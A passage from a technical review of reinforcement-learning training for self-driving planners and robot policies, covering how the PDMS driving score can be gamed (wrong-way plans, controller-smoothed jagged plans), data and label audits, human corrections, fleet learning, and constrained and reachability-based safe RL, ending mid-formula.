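Training on PDMS corrects faults that PDMS measures. DIPOLE raised PDMS from 88.3 to 89.7 and reduced the share of off-road scenes from 3.0% to 2.0%. Liang and colleagues also show test scenes in which the original planner drove off the road or collided and the retrained one did not. They selected these scenes, but the averages also improved.

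They also trained a version on the test scenes, without the recorded drivers' paths. Its PDMS of 94.8 is weak evidence of how well it would drive on new roads, but it happens to equal the human drivers' score.

| | Collision score | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DIPOLE, trained on the test scenes | 99.2 | 98.7 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 94.8 |

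The planner left the road in 1.3% of scenes, but its extra progress offset this in its score. The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which the recorded driver scored below 0.8. The columns do not multiply out to PDMS because the software scores each scene before averaging, as *PlanWAM* (2026) points out.

### Wrong-way driving at no cost

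Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined whether a higher score still means better driving once developers train planners to maximise it. They built 42 pairs of plans across 37 scenes. One plan in each pair followed the route, and the other travelled at the same speed but was shifted up to 3.5 metres to the side, where it ran against the lane's direction. Both plans passed the collision and road checks, with the same time-to-collision and comfort scores and almost the same progress. According to the map, the shifted plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres the wrong way. The average difference in driving score (PDMS) between the paired plans was 0.00002.

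These pairs show that PDMS doesn't penalise wrong-way driving, but not whether training makes planners drive the wrong way, so Zhu and colleagues compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
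| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Direction compliance is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres the wrong way within a second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 for more than 6 metres. Heading jitter adds up how much a plan's rate of turning changes from one half-second to the next, so a straight line or a steady curve has none.

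The fall for Qwen-Drive is too small to distinguish from chance. ReCogDrive-2B's drop of 0.013 increased its shortfall from perfect compliance by about two-thirds. NoRD improved on most measures. It started from a much lower score, so it had more faults that training on PDMS could correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of plans derived from human driving, which may rule out erratic ones, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

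The same problem can appear without any retraining. The TOAD method searches for a higher-scoring plan while keeping the planner's weights fixed. After one round of search, the candidate with the highest predicted score had gained 0.008 in PDMS, but its direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. The plan that TOAD uses kept better direction compliance later in the search. TOAD's search objective penalises discomfort and deviation from an anchor plan.

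Developers can address this by including direction in the score, but the penalty depends on how they do so. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the 42 pairs with direction as one more term in the weighted average, the wrong-way plans lost 0.157 at a weight of 2 and 0.278 at a weight of 5. They lost 0.797 when direction was a multiplier.

NAVSIM's second version uses a multiplier. Its Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, with the weights given in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is

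$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}.$$

$DDC$ is direction compliance, and $TLC$ is 0 if the car crosses a stop line at a red light. $LK$ penalises drifting from the lane's centre for too long. $HC$ applies the comfort limits to the car's recent and planned motion together, and $EC$ checks that successive plans agree in their acceleration and turning. The earlier plan with progress of 0.8 now scores 0.94 if it passes every other check, and 0 if it drives more than six metres in the wrong direction within a second.

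EPDMS also makes an exception for rules the recorded driver broke, giving the planner full marks for them. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that this avoids false penalties, for example where passing a parked van means crossing the centre line. But the exception cancels the whole penalty, so a planner that stays in the oncoming lane long after the van gets the same mark for direction as a driver who pulled back in at once. The software now applies the exception differently, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the change as separate measures.

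Some evidence suggests that including direction in the score helps. When TOAD searched for plans with a high extended score, direction compliance rose slightly on the harder scenes, from 0.9369 to 0.9388. That version used a different planner from the earlier search, so the score may not be the only reason their results differ. *ReactDrive* (2026), from November, still uses the original score, PDMS, and reports direction separately. This lets readers notice a decline in direction compliance but wouldn't stop training from causing one.

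### Differences hidden by pass marks

Direction has no effect on PDMS. Comfort counts only as a pass or fail, and planners failed it in just 410 of 291,504 checks by Zhu and colleagues. They could never fail one of the six comfort limits, on sideways acceleration, because that value is always zero in the car model.

Because the pass mark is so easy, very different plans can get the same score. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate plans per scene. In 274 of 450 scenes, several candidates with different heading jitter tied for the highest PDMS. An average tie included about 147 plans. Heading jitter among the tied plans ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, so choosing by score would not favour the smooth ones.

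Training can make driving rougher without a matching fall in the comfort score. Zhu and colleagues also tested Plan-R1, a planner trained by reinforcement learning for nuPlan, another driving simulator. Its overall score and road-keeping improved and its planned paths became smoother, but its average peak jerk along the road rose by 18%, or by 24% when other vehicles reacted to it. The share of runs that passed the comfort check fell by only 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively.

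A pass/fail threshold for time to collision matters more for safety. A plan that barely clears the threshold scores the same as one with a wide margin, and cutting the margin may let the vehicle make more progress. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, trained a flow-matching planner that takes the desired score as an input. They found that high-scoring plans tend to lie at the edge of the hard safety limits. A generative model reproduces such sharp boundaries imprecisely, so some of its plans break the limits. Without their refinements, asking for a higher score made overall performance worse.

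As a remedy, *FlowR2A* replaces the pass marks for time to collision and road-keeping with a separate value for each moment of the plan. It also adds a little noise to the progress and PDMS values during training, so the planner relies on them less.

Zhu and colleagues similarly replaced the pass mark for comfort with three graded measures. DiffusionDrive v2 still outscored v1 under all three, although the strictest measure cut its lead by 25% to 35%. The graded measures still apply only to the motion produced when the simulated controller follows the plan.

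### Plans that the controller smooths out

The controller can't follow every sudden change in a plan, so the car's motion is smoother than the plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in ReCogDrive-2B's plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car's motion along the road. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans directly, which removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. Training on PDMS therefore does little to prevent jagged plans.

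If the real car uses the same kind of controller, passengers may never feel the difference. Zhu and colleagues accept that such smoothing is not a fault in itself, but they wanted to know whether the gains would hold if the car followed its plans differently.

The test used WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each planner drove through 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half-second for four seconds. In one condition, the usual controller followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at its planned position. Traffic, scoring and each planner's first plan were identical in both.

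| Planner | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Each cell gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, without and with search. All five planners improved with the controller, but three got much worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

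The damage built up through replanning. When the researchers kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback lowered its score after reinforcement learning by only 0.005. In an earlier set of 287 playback runs, 83% of the trained planner's plans included slowing down between the first half-second and the next. But in 88% of cases, the next plan set a higher speed than the previous one had predicted for the same moment. Across all cases, the predicted speed rose by an average of 2.2 m/s, so the planner kept postponing the braking. In one scene, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road at a junction. The imitation-trained version stopped first, then continued towards the same junction and stayed on the road.

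The experiment shows that a gain measured with one controller can become a loss with another, so a manufacturer that changes the controller after training can't assume the gain will remain. It doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes real driving worse, or which feature of the plans caused the reversals. Playback is unrealistic because no real car can jump to its planned position. The scenes were also short and selected for difficulty, and other traffic did not react.

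Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the planned motion alongside the car's actual motion, and checking whether gains persist with a different controller and repeated replanning. EPDMS partly follows these recommendations. Its two-stage version compares successive plans and also scores the planner again from artificial follow-up scenes. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the final score is the result from the original scene multiplied by a weighted sum of the follow-up results.

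The three planners that had failed under playback looked much worse on this version. Reinforcement learning had raised their PDMS by 0.063 to 0.105 on the same 450 original scenes, but their two-stage scores changed by between −0.008 and +0.003, which is indistinguishable from no change. In the follow-up scenes, the share of checks in which successive plans agreed fell from 65–69% to 15–35%. NoRD kept a clear gain of 0.079. Used as a test, EPDMS therefore exposes problems that PDMS misses. Zhu and colleagues did not retrain these planners on EPDMS, so their results can't show what faults it would produce as a training target.

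### Adding human likeness to the reward

No formula can list every kind of bad driving, so some developers also reward plans for resembling human ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use

$$R = \omega_1 \log S_{\text{im}} + \omega_2 \log NC + \omega_3 \log DAC + \omega_4 \log \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12},$$

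where $S_{\text{im}}$ measures similarity to the recorded driver and the weights $\omega$ set the balance. The logarithms make the reward fall steeply when the collision or road score approaches zero, so extra progress can't make up for it. PDMS already has this property because it multiplies those scores. The similarity term is the larger change. It can penalise a plan in the wrong lane even though the formula has no rule about direction.

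Chen and colleagues also train the planner's progress estimate only on plans that pass the collision and road checks. They choose examples of good and bad plans only from the quarter of candidates closest to the recorded driver's path. This partly restores the drawback PDMS was meant to remove, since a safe plan loses reward for being unusual.

A planner that drives like a human can still lose its gains under a different controller. Qwen-Drive's training reward included a term for staying close to the recorded path, and its direction compliance and heading jitter hardly changed. Yet it lost more under playback than any other planner in the study.

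## Collecting data, labels and human corrections

Developers can catch some of these faults before training starts by checking what the recordings contain and how people labeled them. But collecting data introduces faults of its own, and policies copy some of them directly.

### What an audit looks for

For the drawer arm, an auditor would first check which handles, starting positions and pulling forces the recordings cover. If no recorded pull exceeds 25 newtons, the developer can find that out before a policy tries a harder one. Auditors also need to estimate how common an event could be when the recordings contain no examples of it. If a log covers 1,000 passes of the parked van and no child appears in any of them, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. It therefore can't rule out the true rate in the earlier example, which was 1 in 2,000.

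Failures are often scarce in training data. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) points out that large robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, although every policy test produces failures that developers could keep. The paper's dataset contains 3,118 attempts by seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, and 73% of those attempts failed. Filtering can also remove failures from driving datasets. For example, some of the low-scoring scenes that NAVSIM leaves out may be near misses.

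Software can find many sensor and timing faults. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) audited 10,207 hours of recordings frame by frame, flagging sudden jumps in speed and checking whether the joint angles matched the recorded gripper position to within 1 cm and 2 degrees. It marked bad frames instead of deleting them, so later users can review each decision. Other faults need a person to find them, so quality-control staff for *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) watch the videos and apply twelve criteria, including unintended contact. The operators who make the recordings work in rotating shifts because tired people make worse ones.

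An outsider often can't begin such an audit. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers on vision-language-action models report the quantity of their training data in incompatible units or not at all.

### Who labeled what, and by which rule

In the dataset by Selvaraj and colleagues, one operator supervised three robot stations and labeled every attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. The released rewards are zero for both suboptimal and failed attempts. A developer who merged this dataset with one that counts a sloppy finish as a success would reward the same behaviour in one part of the data and not in the other.

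A second rater can show how far a label depends on the person. Raw agreement is misleading when most attempts succeed, so auditors often use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both raters pass 95% of attempts, chance alone gives 90.5% agreement. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only 0.16, so the raters barely agree on which attempts failed.

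The recording procedure can also reveal the label. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful recordings at completion but let failures run until the operator stopped them. They warn that a model can therefore infer the label from the video's length or the idle time at its end. A reward model with this flaw could score well on held-out recordings and then reward a robot for ending an attempt early.

Failed attempts can be hard to label because much of the attempt may have gone well. *ValueFormer* (2026) compares ways to label them for a robot that makes sandwiches. The best method gave the frames before the failure the values they would have had in a successful attempt. Its validation error was 3.5 times lower than the nearest alternative's, probably because the value model no longer had to learn two different targets for nearly identical images.

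### What wrong labels cost

Random label errors do limited damage. In *PAVE* (2026), researchers flipped 10% of the labels on a policy's own attempts, and success on a simulated benchmark fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. With 20% flipped, it fell to 82.7%. This fits the earlier calculation for random reward errors. The researchers caution that systematic errors on rare recovery situations are a different risk and need a targeted audit.

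The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to harm. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives mislabeling rates for robots that search for an object and then handle it. On two bookshelf tasks, about 2.7% and 68.8% of the training episodes had wrong rewards, yet the robots completed both tasks 44.4% of the time. On a more complex task, they succeeded 50% of the time with expert data (6.0% mislabeled) and 20% of the time with poorer data (12.8% mislabeled). Labels alone can't explain that gap, because the demonstrations also differed in quality.

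Instructions are labels too, and a wrong one is hard to spot when the recorded movement is good. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) gave 30% of a real robot's recordings a wrong instruction. Their software compares each recording with similar ones, separately for each camera and for the joint data, and flags it if most of those have a different instruction. They then trained policies on three versions of the dataset.

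| Treatment of flagged recordings | Success, all stages | Success, placing the object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 50% |
| Deleted | 78.8% | 40% |
| Given the suggested instruction | 90.0% | 65% |

With 80 trials per row, the gain from deletion could be chance, but the gain from relabelling is too large for that. The placing results, which rest on only 20 trials each, suggest that deletion helped less because it also removed valid examples of a difficult movement. The method needs a fixed list of possible instructions, so it can't yet audit free-form ones.

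Ordinary success rates do not always show the benefit of clean instructions. On a simulated object-picking benchmark, success was about the same with flagged recordings deleted (83.2%) as with them kept (86.2%). Holk and colleagues then asked for a different object from the one paired with each scene in training. The policy trained on uncleaned data still grasped the familiar object in 40.3% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the policy trained on cleaned data. This error is similar to the wrong-drawer failure described earlier, and auditing the data made it less frequent.

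### Faults from equipment and operators

A recording of a robot completing a task successfully can still teach a policy the wrong behavior. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team measured several such cases in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection. In one test, a block lay outside the robot's view and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Some operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it. Policies trained on their recordings chose the correct arm about half the time. The policy trained on recordings in which operators first leaned the robot over to look chose correctly in all 30 trials.

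The same gap could matter in driving. If a driver slows for a child the car's cameras can't see, the recording shows the car slowing for no visible reason.

Joint sensors cause a less visible fault, because the angle that counts as zero can differ between robots. The Maniformer team trained policies on 100 recordings of a test-tube task, with the joint readings shifted in some or all of them. With 25 unshifted recordings and 75 shifted ones, success was 66.7%, about the same as with clean data. When all the recordings were shifted, success fell to 26.7%, or to 20% if the shifts averaged zero. When the robot that ran the policy was itself miscalibrated, all 30 trials failed. Developers can therefore tolerate much old, inconsistent data, but they need to check the robot's calibration before each deployment. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) also traced a slow drift in its policies to sensor offsets and corrected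 these for each robot.

Policies also learn operators' habits. Maniformer replaced up to 80% of its demonstrations with successful ones that contained pauses and detours. The resulting policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance, and the slowest took 29% longer. A filter that accepts every successful demonstration would not remove any of these. Better controls can prevent some bad habits. When the arm yielded on contact instead of holding its position rigidly, peak contact forces during demonstrations fell by 55% to 71%. Maniformer does not report whether policies trained on those demonstrations were also gentler.

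### How a correction becomes training data

Demonstrations mostly show what to do when things go well. To collect examples of recovering from mistakes, developers let the robot run while a person watches. If a robot arm opening a drawer grips the handle badly, the person takes over the controls, repositions the gripper and pulls the drawer open. Software stores the correction, and the next round of training includes it.

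For box assembly, Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with human interventions in each round of RECAP. Every saved correction gets the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. They then retrain both the value function and the policy from the pretrained models rather than from the previous round's, which they found helps avoid drift over several rounds. Each round still uses the earlier data, so a harmful correction labeled positive stays in the training data for every later round.

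Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators may not act in the best way and that taking over can disrupt a run. They consider corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot behaviours it would not find alone, while autonomous attempts let it learn from its own successes and failures. Because corrections get a positive label, an operator who frees a jammed drawer with a hard tug adds that tug to the data as an example to follow. A second person could review each correction before it gets that label.

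*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people correct robots in practice. Eight participants supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled, and the robot's action at that moment was usually no worse than its actions at other times. Their corrections were less effective than full demonstrations. A person who waits for a stall might let a robot yank a drawer open violently, because the task is still progressing. The study did not test dangerous actions, so this concern is untested.

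Rewarding corrections can backfire in a critic that learns from its own estimates. Suppose software adds a bonus $b$ whenever a person takes over. Backups then pass the bonus to earlier steps, and the critic learns to value the mistake that brought the person in. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward $r$, and the other, which trains the policy, uses the target

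$$y = r + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human action}] + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Because the future value comes from the task-only critic, the bonus stays with the corrected action.

The moments before a human takes over are also worth storing, because they show what trouble looks like. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compared a model trained to recognise frames recorded during corrections with one trained to recognise the robot-controlled frames just before them. On ten new autonomous runs, the first model never signalled a need for correction, while the second did so in all ten.

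Some developers want to remove the human corrector. In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), a robot that fails an attempt uses its critic to find the movements after which the estimated value dropped most and to choose alternatives. The policy trains on these alternatives for ten steps, and the robot then tries again with small random changes to its movements. On six simulated tasks, plain retries raised success from 47.0% to 59.1%, and this method reached 63.4%. The gain over plain retries is modest, and nobody reviews the update before the robot moves again in a scene it has already disturbed.

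### Learning from a working fleet

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) continuously trains 16 two-armed robots that restock groceries, make drinks and pack shoes. The robots upload each finished attempt, labelled as a success or failure, to a central computer, which trains a critic and a shared policy on an equal mix of old and new data. Every 50 training steps, the computer sends the latest policy to all the robots. Four hours of this produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. The average score across eight tasks was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for imitation alone and 0.88 for reinforcement learning on the old data.

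Wang and colleagues describe only one human check between new data and a new policy, the label on each attempt. They mention no test or approval of an updated policy before it reaches the robots. In one eight-hour run, a new attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the training computer, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Allowing for training time, a mistake on one robot could influence the other 15 within minutes. The system limits sudden changes by anchoring the policy to a fixed imitation-trained version and using the lower of two critics' estimates. Neither measure detects harm, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit safety modelling as a limitation.

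Human rescues make the feedback risk worse. An attempt that succeeds after an operator takes over earns the same reward of 1 as an unaided success. The critic can therefore learn to assign a high value to a teapot about to tip over, because a person always caught it during data collection. Marking rescued attempts separately, or giving them less reward, would reduce this error.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a more cautious use of failures, with up to 96 robots. Initial training includes human corrections, but afterwards operators only label attempts and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches successful attempts for similar moments. The policy is trained more often to copy the actions from those successes, and never to copy actions from failed attempts. On two robots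 that had supplied no training data, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials, depending on the task.

This protection depends on accurate success labels. Suppose 1% of attempts to pack a phone use a shortcut that bends a cable. Operators don't notice the cable and pass 95% of those attempts, compared with 75% of the careful ones. If each round trains the policy to copy only the latest successes, the odds of the shortcut grow by a factor of 95/75 per round. The shortcut would appear in about 10% of attempts after ten rounds and in more than half after twenty, while the recorded success rate kept rising. Occasionally inspecting successful attempts closely could catch this problem, which inspecting only failures would miss.

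Wang and colleagues criticise RECAP's cycle of collecting data, training and redeploying as slow to adapt, but the delay gives developers a chance to inspect the data and test the policy. If a fleet updated every few minutes, its developers would have to add such a pause deliberately.

### Recording danger without causing it

If a child appears once in every 2,000 passes of the parked van, a fleet needs about 6,000 passes for a 95% chance of recording at least one child, and 200,000 to record a hundred on average. These encounters are near misses if the car passes slowly enough to stop. Collecting the same data at 40 km/h would be irresponsible because the car might not stop in time.

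Staged failures are one substitute for real ones. Wang and colleagues had operators deliberately steer robots into failures and edge cases, which supplied 187.9 of their 652.5 hours of initial data. They did not measure how much these hours helped. Staging also covers only the failures that someone thinks of and is willing to cause. An operator might spill tea, for example, but would not scald someone's hand. Every staged recording counts as unsuccessful, so even the competent movements in it earn no reward.

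Another option is to record the dangerous action without carrying it out. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), an operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned motion in the real workspace, and takes over if the plan looks wrong. Software stores the rejected plan with the operator's correction, and the policy learns to prefer the correction. The recording contains the operator's judgement but no outcome, so it can't show whether the plan would have caused harm. The operator also has to recognise the danger in time.

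Simulation can supply outcomes at no physical risk. In the earlier wrong-drawer experiment, the fault seen in simulation also appeared on the physical arm, but the real cabinet had been built to match the simulated one. For rare hazards, the designer must also choose how often they occur in the simulation. In the earlier van example, with a child in one pass in 2,000, the pass at 40 km/h was worth 8 points and ranked below the fastest recorded pass, worth 11. If the designer guesses one in 10,000, the 40 km/h pass is worth 12 and ranks above it, even if the simulator renders the child and the car perfectly. The best source for that rate is the log of near misses at low speed, provided nobody has filtered them out.

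## Safety limits kept apart from the task reward

Better data and labels make a reward more accurate, but other gains can still outweigh a penalty for harm inside that reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each second it saves and loses 100 for a collision. A shortcut that saves ten seconds then raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points of collision risk. A penalty of 10,000 would lower that limit to 0.1 percentage points. But the penalty alone doesn't determine how many collisions to expect, because that also depends on how much time the available shortcuts save. RECAP's penalty for failure sets a similar trade-off between time and failed attempts.

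### A limit on expected cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer states the acceptable amount of harm directly. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. Software usually works on an equivalent problem without the side condition:

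$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left[J_C(\pi) - d\right].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of cost. The developer doesn't have to guess its value, because after each batch of attempts, software raises $\lambda$ if the average cost was above $d$ and lowers it if the average cost was below $d$.

Suppose the shortcut that saves ten seconds causes a collision in 5% of attempts, and the limit is 1%. A policy that always takes the shortcut exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 200$, the shortcut's expected penalty is 10 points, which cancels the ten seconds saved. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut in one attempt out of five, which brings the average collision rate to 1%. A fleet making 10,000 attempts a day would then average 100 collisions a day and still satisfy the constraint. *Physical AI* notes that a limit on an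 expected value does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* why setting the cost limit $d$ to zero works badly. Costs are never negative, so a policy meets this limit only if its estimated total cost is exactly zero, and small errors in a learned estimate make nearly every policy look unsafe.

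*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a constrained method to a vision-language-action model. The simulated robot finds objects in a home, picks them up, or does both. The cost counts violations such as repeated collisions in a narrow corner, knocking over fragile items or touching a hot stove. The paper compares the method with training on the task reward alone and with subtracting the costs from the reward.

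| Training | Find: success, cost | Pick up: success, cost | Find and pick up: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82%, 12.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 61%, 43.4 |
| Reward minus costs | 75%, 4.8 | 92%, 7.5 | 45%, 18.2 |
| Constrained | 87%, 1.9 | 93%, 0.4 | 64%, 8.1 |

The constrained policy is better in every column, and on the picking task the simple penalty did not improve safety. But the constrained robot still averaged about eight units of safety cost per attempt on the hardest task (the paper also gives 9.0 for the same result). The limit was 20% of the cost that reward-only training settled at, which may be far more than a household would accept.

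The robot also learns from the constraint only about hazards that occur in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the staged hazards, its safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. But the robot remained cautious on tasks it could not complete at all, where its average safety cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for reward-only training.

In *SafeDojo* (2026), the policy practices in a learned video model that predicts what the cameras would show, so collisions during training cause no damage. A separate network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the constraint applies to the average of the 16 highest predictions. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target, the policy finished 53.3% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA's method. With obstacles further away, both methods scored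 about 50%.

At the chosen stage of training, the predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit of 0.2. In the first test, the policy completed 64.5% of attempts, but about one in nine of all attempts succeeded after hitting something. The paper acknowledges that keeping the predicted cost within the limit does not prove that the robot stays within it in use.

The starting value of the multiplier $\lambda$ also affects the results, although in theory $\lambda$ adjusts automatically. *SafeDojo* makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, which leaves $\lambda$ little time to adjust. On one task, collision-free success was 38% when $\lambda$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

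### Estimating whether harm is still avoidable

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle blocks the road 8 metres ahead, the car has not hit anything yet, but a collision is already certain unless it can steer away. A safety value function is a learned estimate of this difference. Let $h(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, such as the distance to the obstacle, with negative values for a violation. The safety value is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe:

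$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t\ge 0} h(s_t).$$

In this example it is −2 at 8 metres, although the current margin is +8. At 12 metres it is +2. Engineers call this Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and they can compute it exactly for simple systems. For robots with cameras, a network learns it from recorded steps, much as an ordinary critic does, with the target

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\left\{h(s),\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]\right\}.$$

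An ordinary critic adds up rewards. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one violation.

The formula takes the worst case over time but averages over random outcomes. In the van example, suppose the next state has a value of +2 in 1,999 of 2,000 passes and −2 in the one where a child steps out. The average is 1.998, so the critic rates the fast pass as safe. Like any critic, it can also make extrapolation errors, and if it overestimates the value of a dangerous state, that state looks recoverable.

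Zheng and colleagues used such a function in FISOR, a 2024 method that trains a diffusion policy entirely from recordings. Their safety critic avoids unrecorded actions with a mirrored version of IQL's loss. The policy then imitates the recordings with the weights

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)} & \text{if } V_{\text{safe}}(s)\ge 0 \text{ and } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } V_{\text{safe}}(s)\ge 0 \text{ and } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)< 0,\\ e^{\alpha_2 A_{\text{safe}}(s,a)} & \text{if } V_{\text{safe}}(s)<0. \end{cases}$$

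Here $A_r$ is the task advantage and $A_{\text{safe}}$ the safety advantage. Unlike ordinary weighted regression, FISOR completely drops a recorded action when the critic predicts that it would lead to an avoidable violation. Where no safe option remains, FISOR ignores the task reward and trains the policy to limit the damage. In operation, the policy generates 16 candidate actions and the robot carries out the one with the best safety value.

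FISOR was the only one of seven methods to stay below the cost limit on all 26 simulated tasks. The limit was 5 or 10 units per attempt. Although FISOR aims for no violations, its average cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks, and on one car-pushing task it was about 9 units. Its caution also reduced task performance. On a group of running and circling tasks, its average score was 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain imitation, which exceeded the limit by a factor of ten. Removing FISOR's rule for unsafe states raised the cost on one task from a quarter of the limit to more than four times the limit.

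*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies the same division to vision-language-action models trained in simulation. When the safety critic rates the policy's action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it uses only the critic's slope, which moves the action towards a higher safety value. The safety margins come from a vision-language model that answers fixed questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Software then calibrates these answers against one label per attempt, recording whether anything unsafe happened.

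On five simulated tasks, the safety cost was between 21% and 74% lower than with SafeVLA's method. The share of attempts that reached the goal without any violation rose on every task, but only to between 32% and 68%. Tayal and Nambi attribute these gains to switching between the two kinds of training. Their comparison on a small wheeled robot supports this more strongly for success than for safety. SafeVLA's method had a safety cost of 14.6. Using the new critic as an ordinary penalty reduced this to 7.8, and the switch reduced it only slightly further, to 6.9, while success rose from 33% to 54%.

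Replacing the detailed image scores with a plain collision signal lowered the cost on two of the four tasks tested, from 6.9 to 2.8 on the wheeled robot and from 3.5 to 1.2 on a robot arm, but success was much lower too. Tayal and Nambi list very rare hazards as a limitation, because the critic needs enough experience near the limit of what is safe. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

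A positive safety value means that some policy could keep the robot safe from its current state, but the robot's own policy may not. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) therefore define an action's value, leaving aside extra weights for reward and cost, as the probability that the existing policy completes the task safely after that action. An action that passes every immediate check but leaves this probability at zero is a "safe dead end". For example, retrying a blocked doorway is a safe dead end if the robot's policy would just keep retrying, even if another controller could find a way round.

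Computing this probability during operation is too slow, so VICS-G approximately scores a few candidate actions, and only when an alarm marks the policy's first choice as doubtful. In six settings on SafeVLA's benchmark, it lowered the average cost by between 1.9% and 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 points of the original policy's. It needs no retraining, but if the alarm misses a dead end, VICS-G does not score the alternatives.

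### Filtering actions as the robot moves

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA shape the policy in training and then leave it to run unchecked. A safety filter works during operation: it takes each action the policy proposes and changes it only if it would break a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a margin $h(x)$ that is at least zero in every safe state $x$, and require

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

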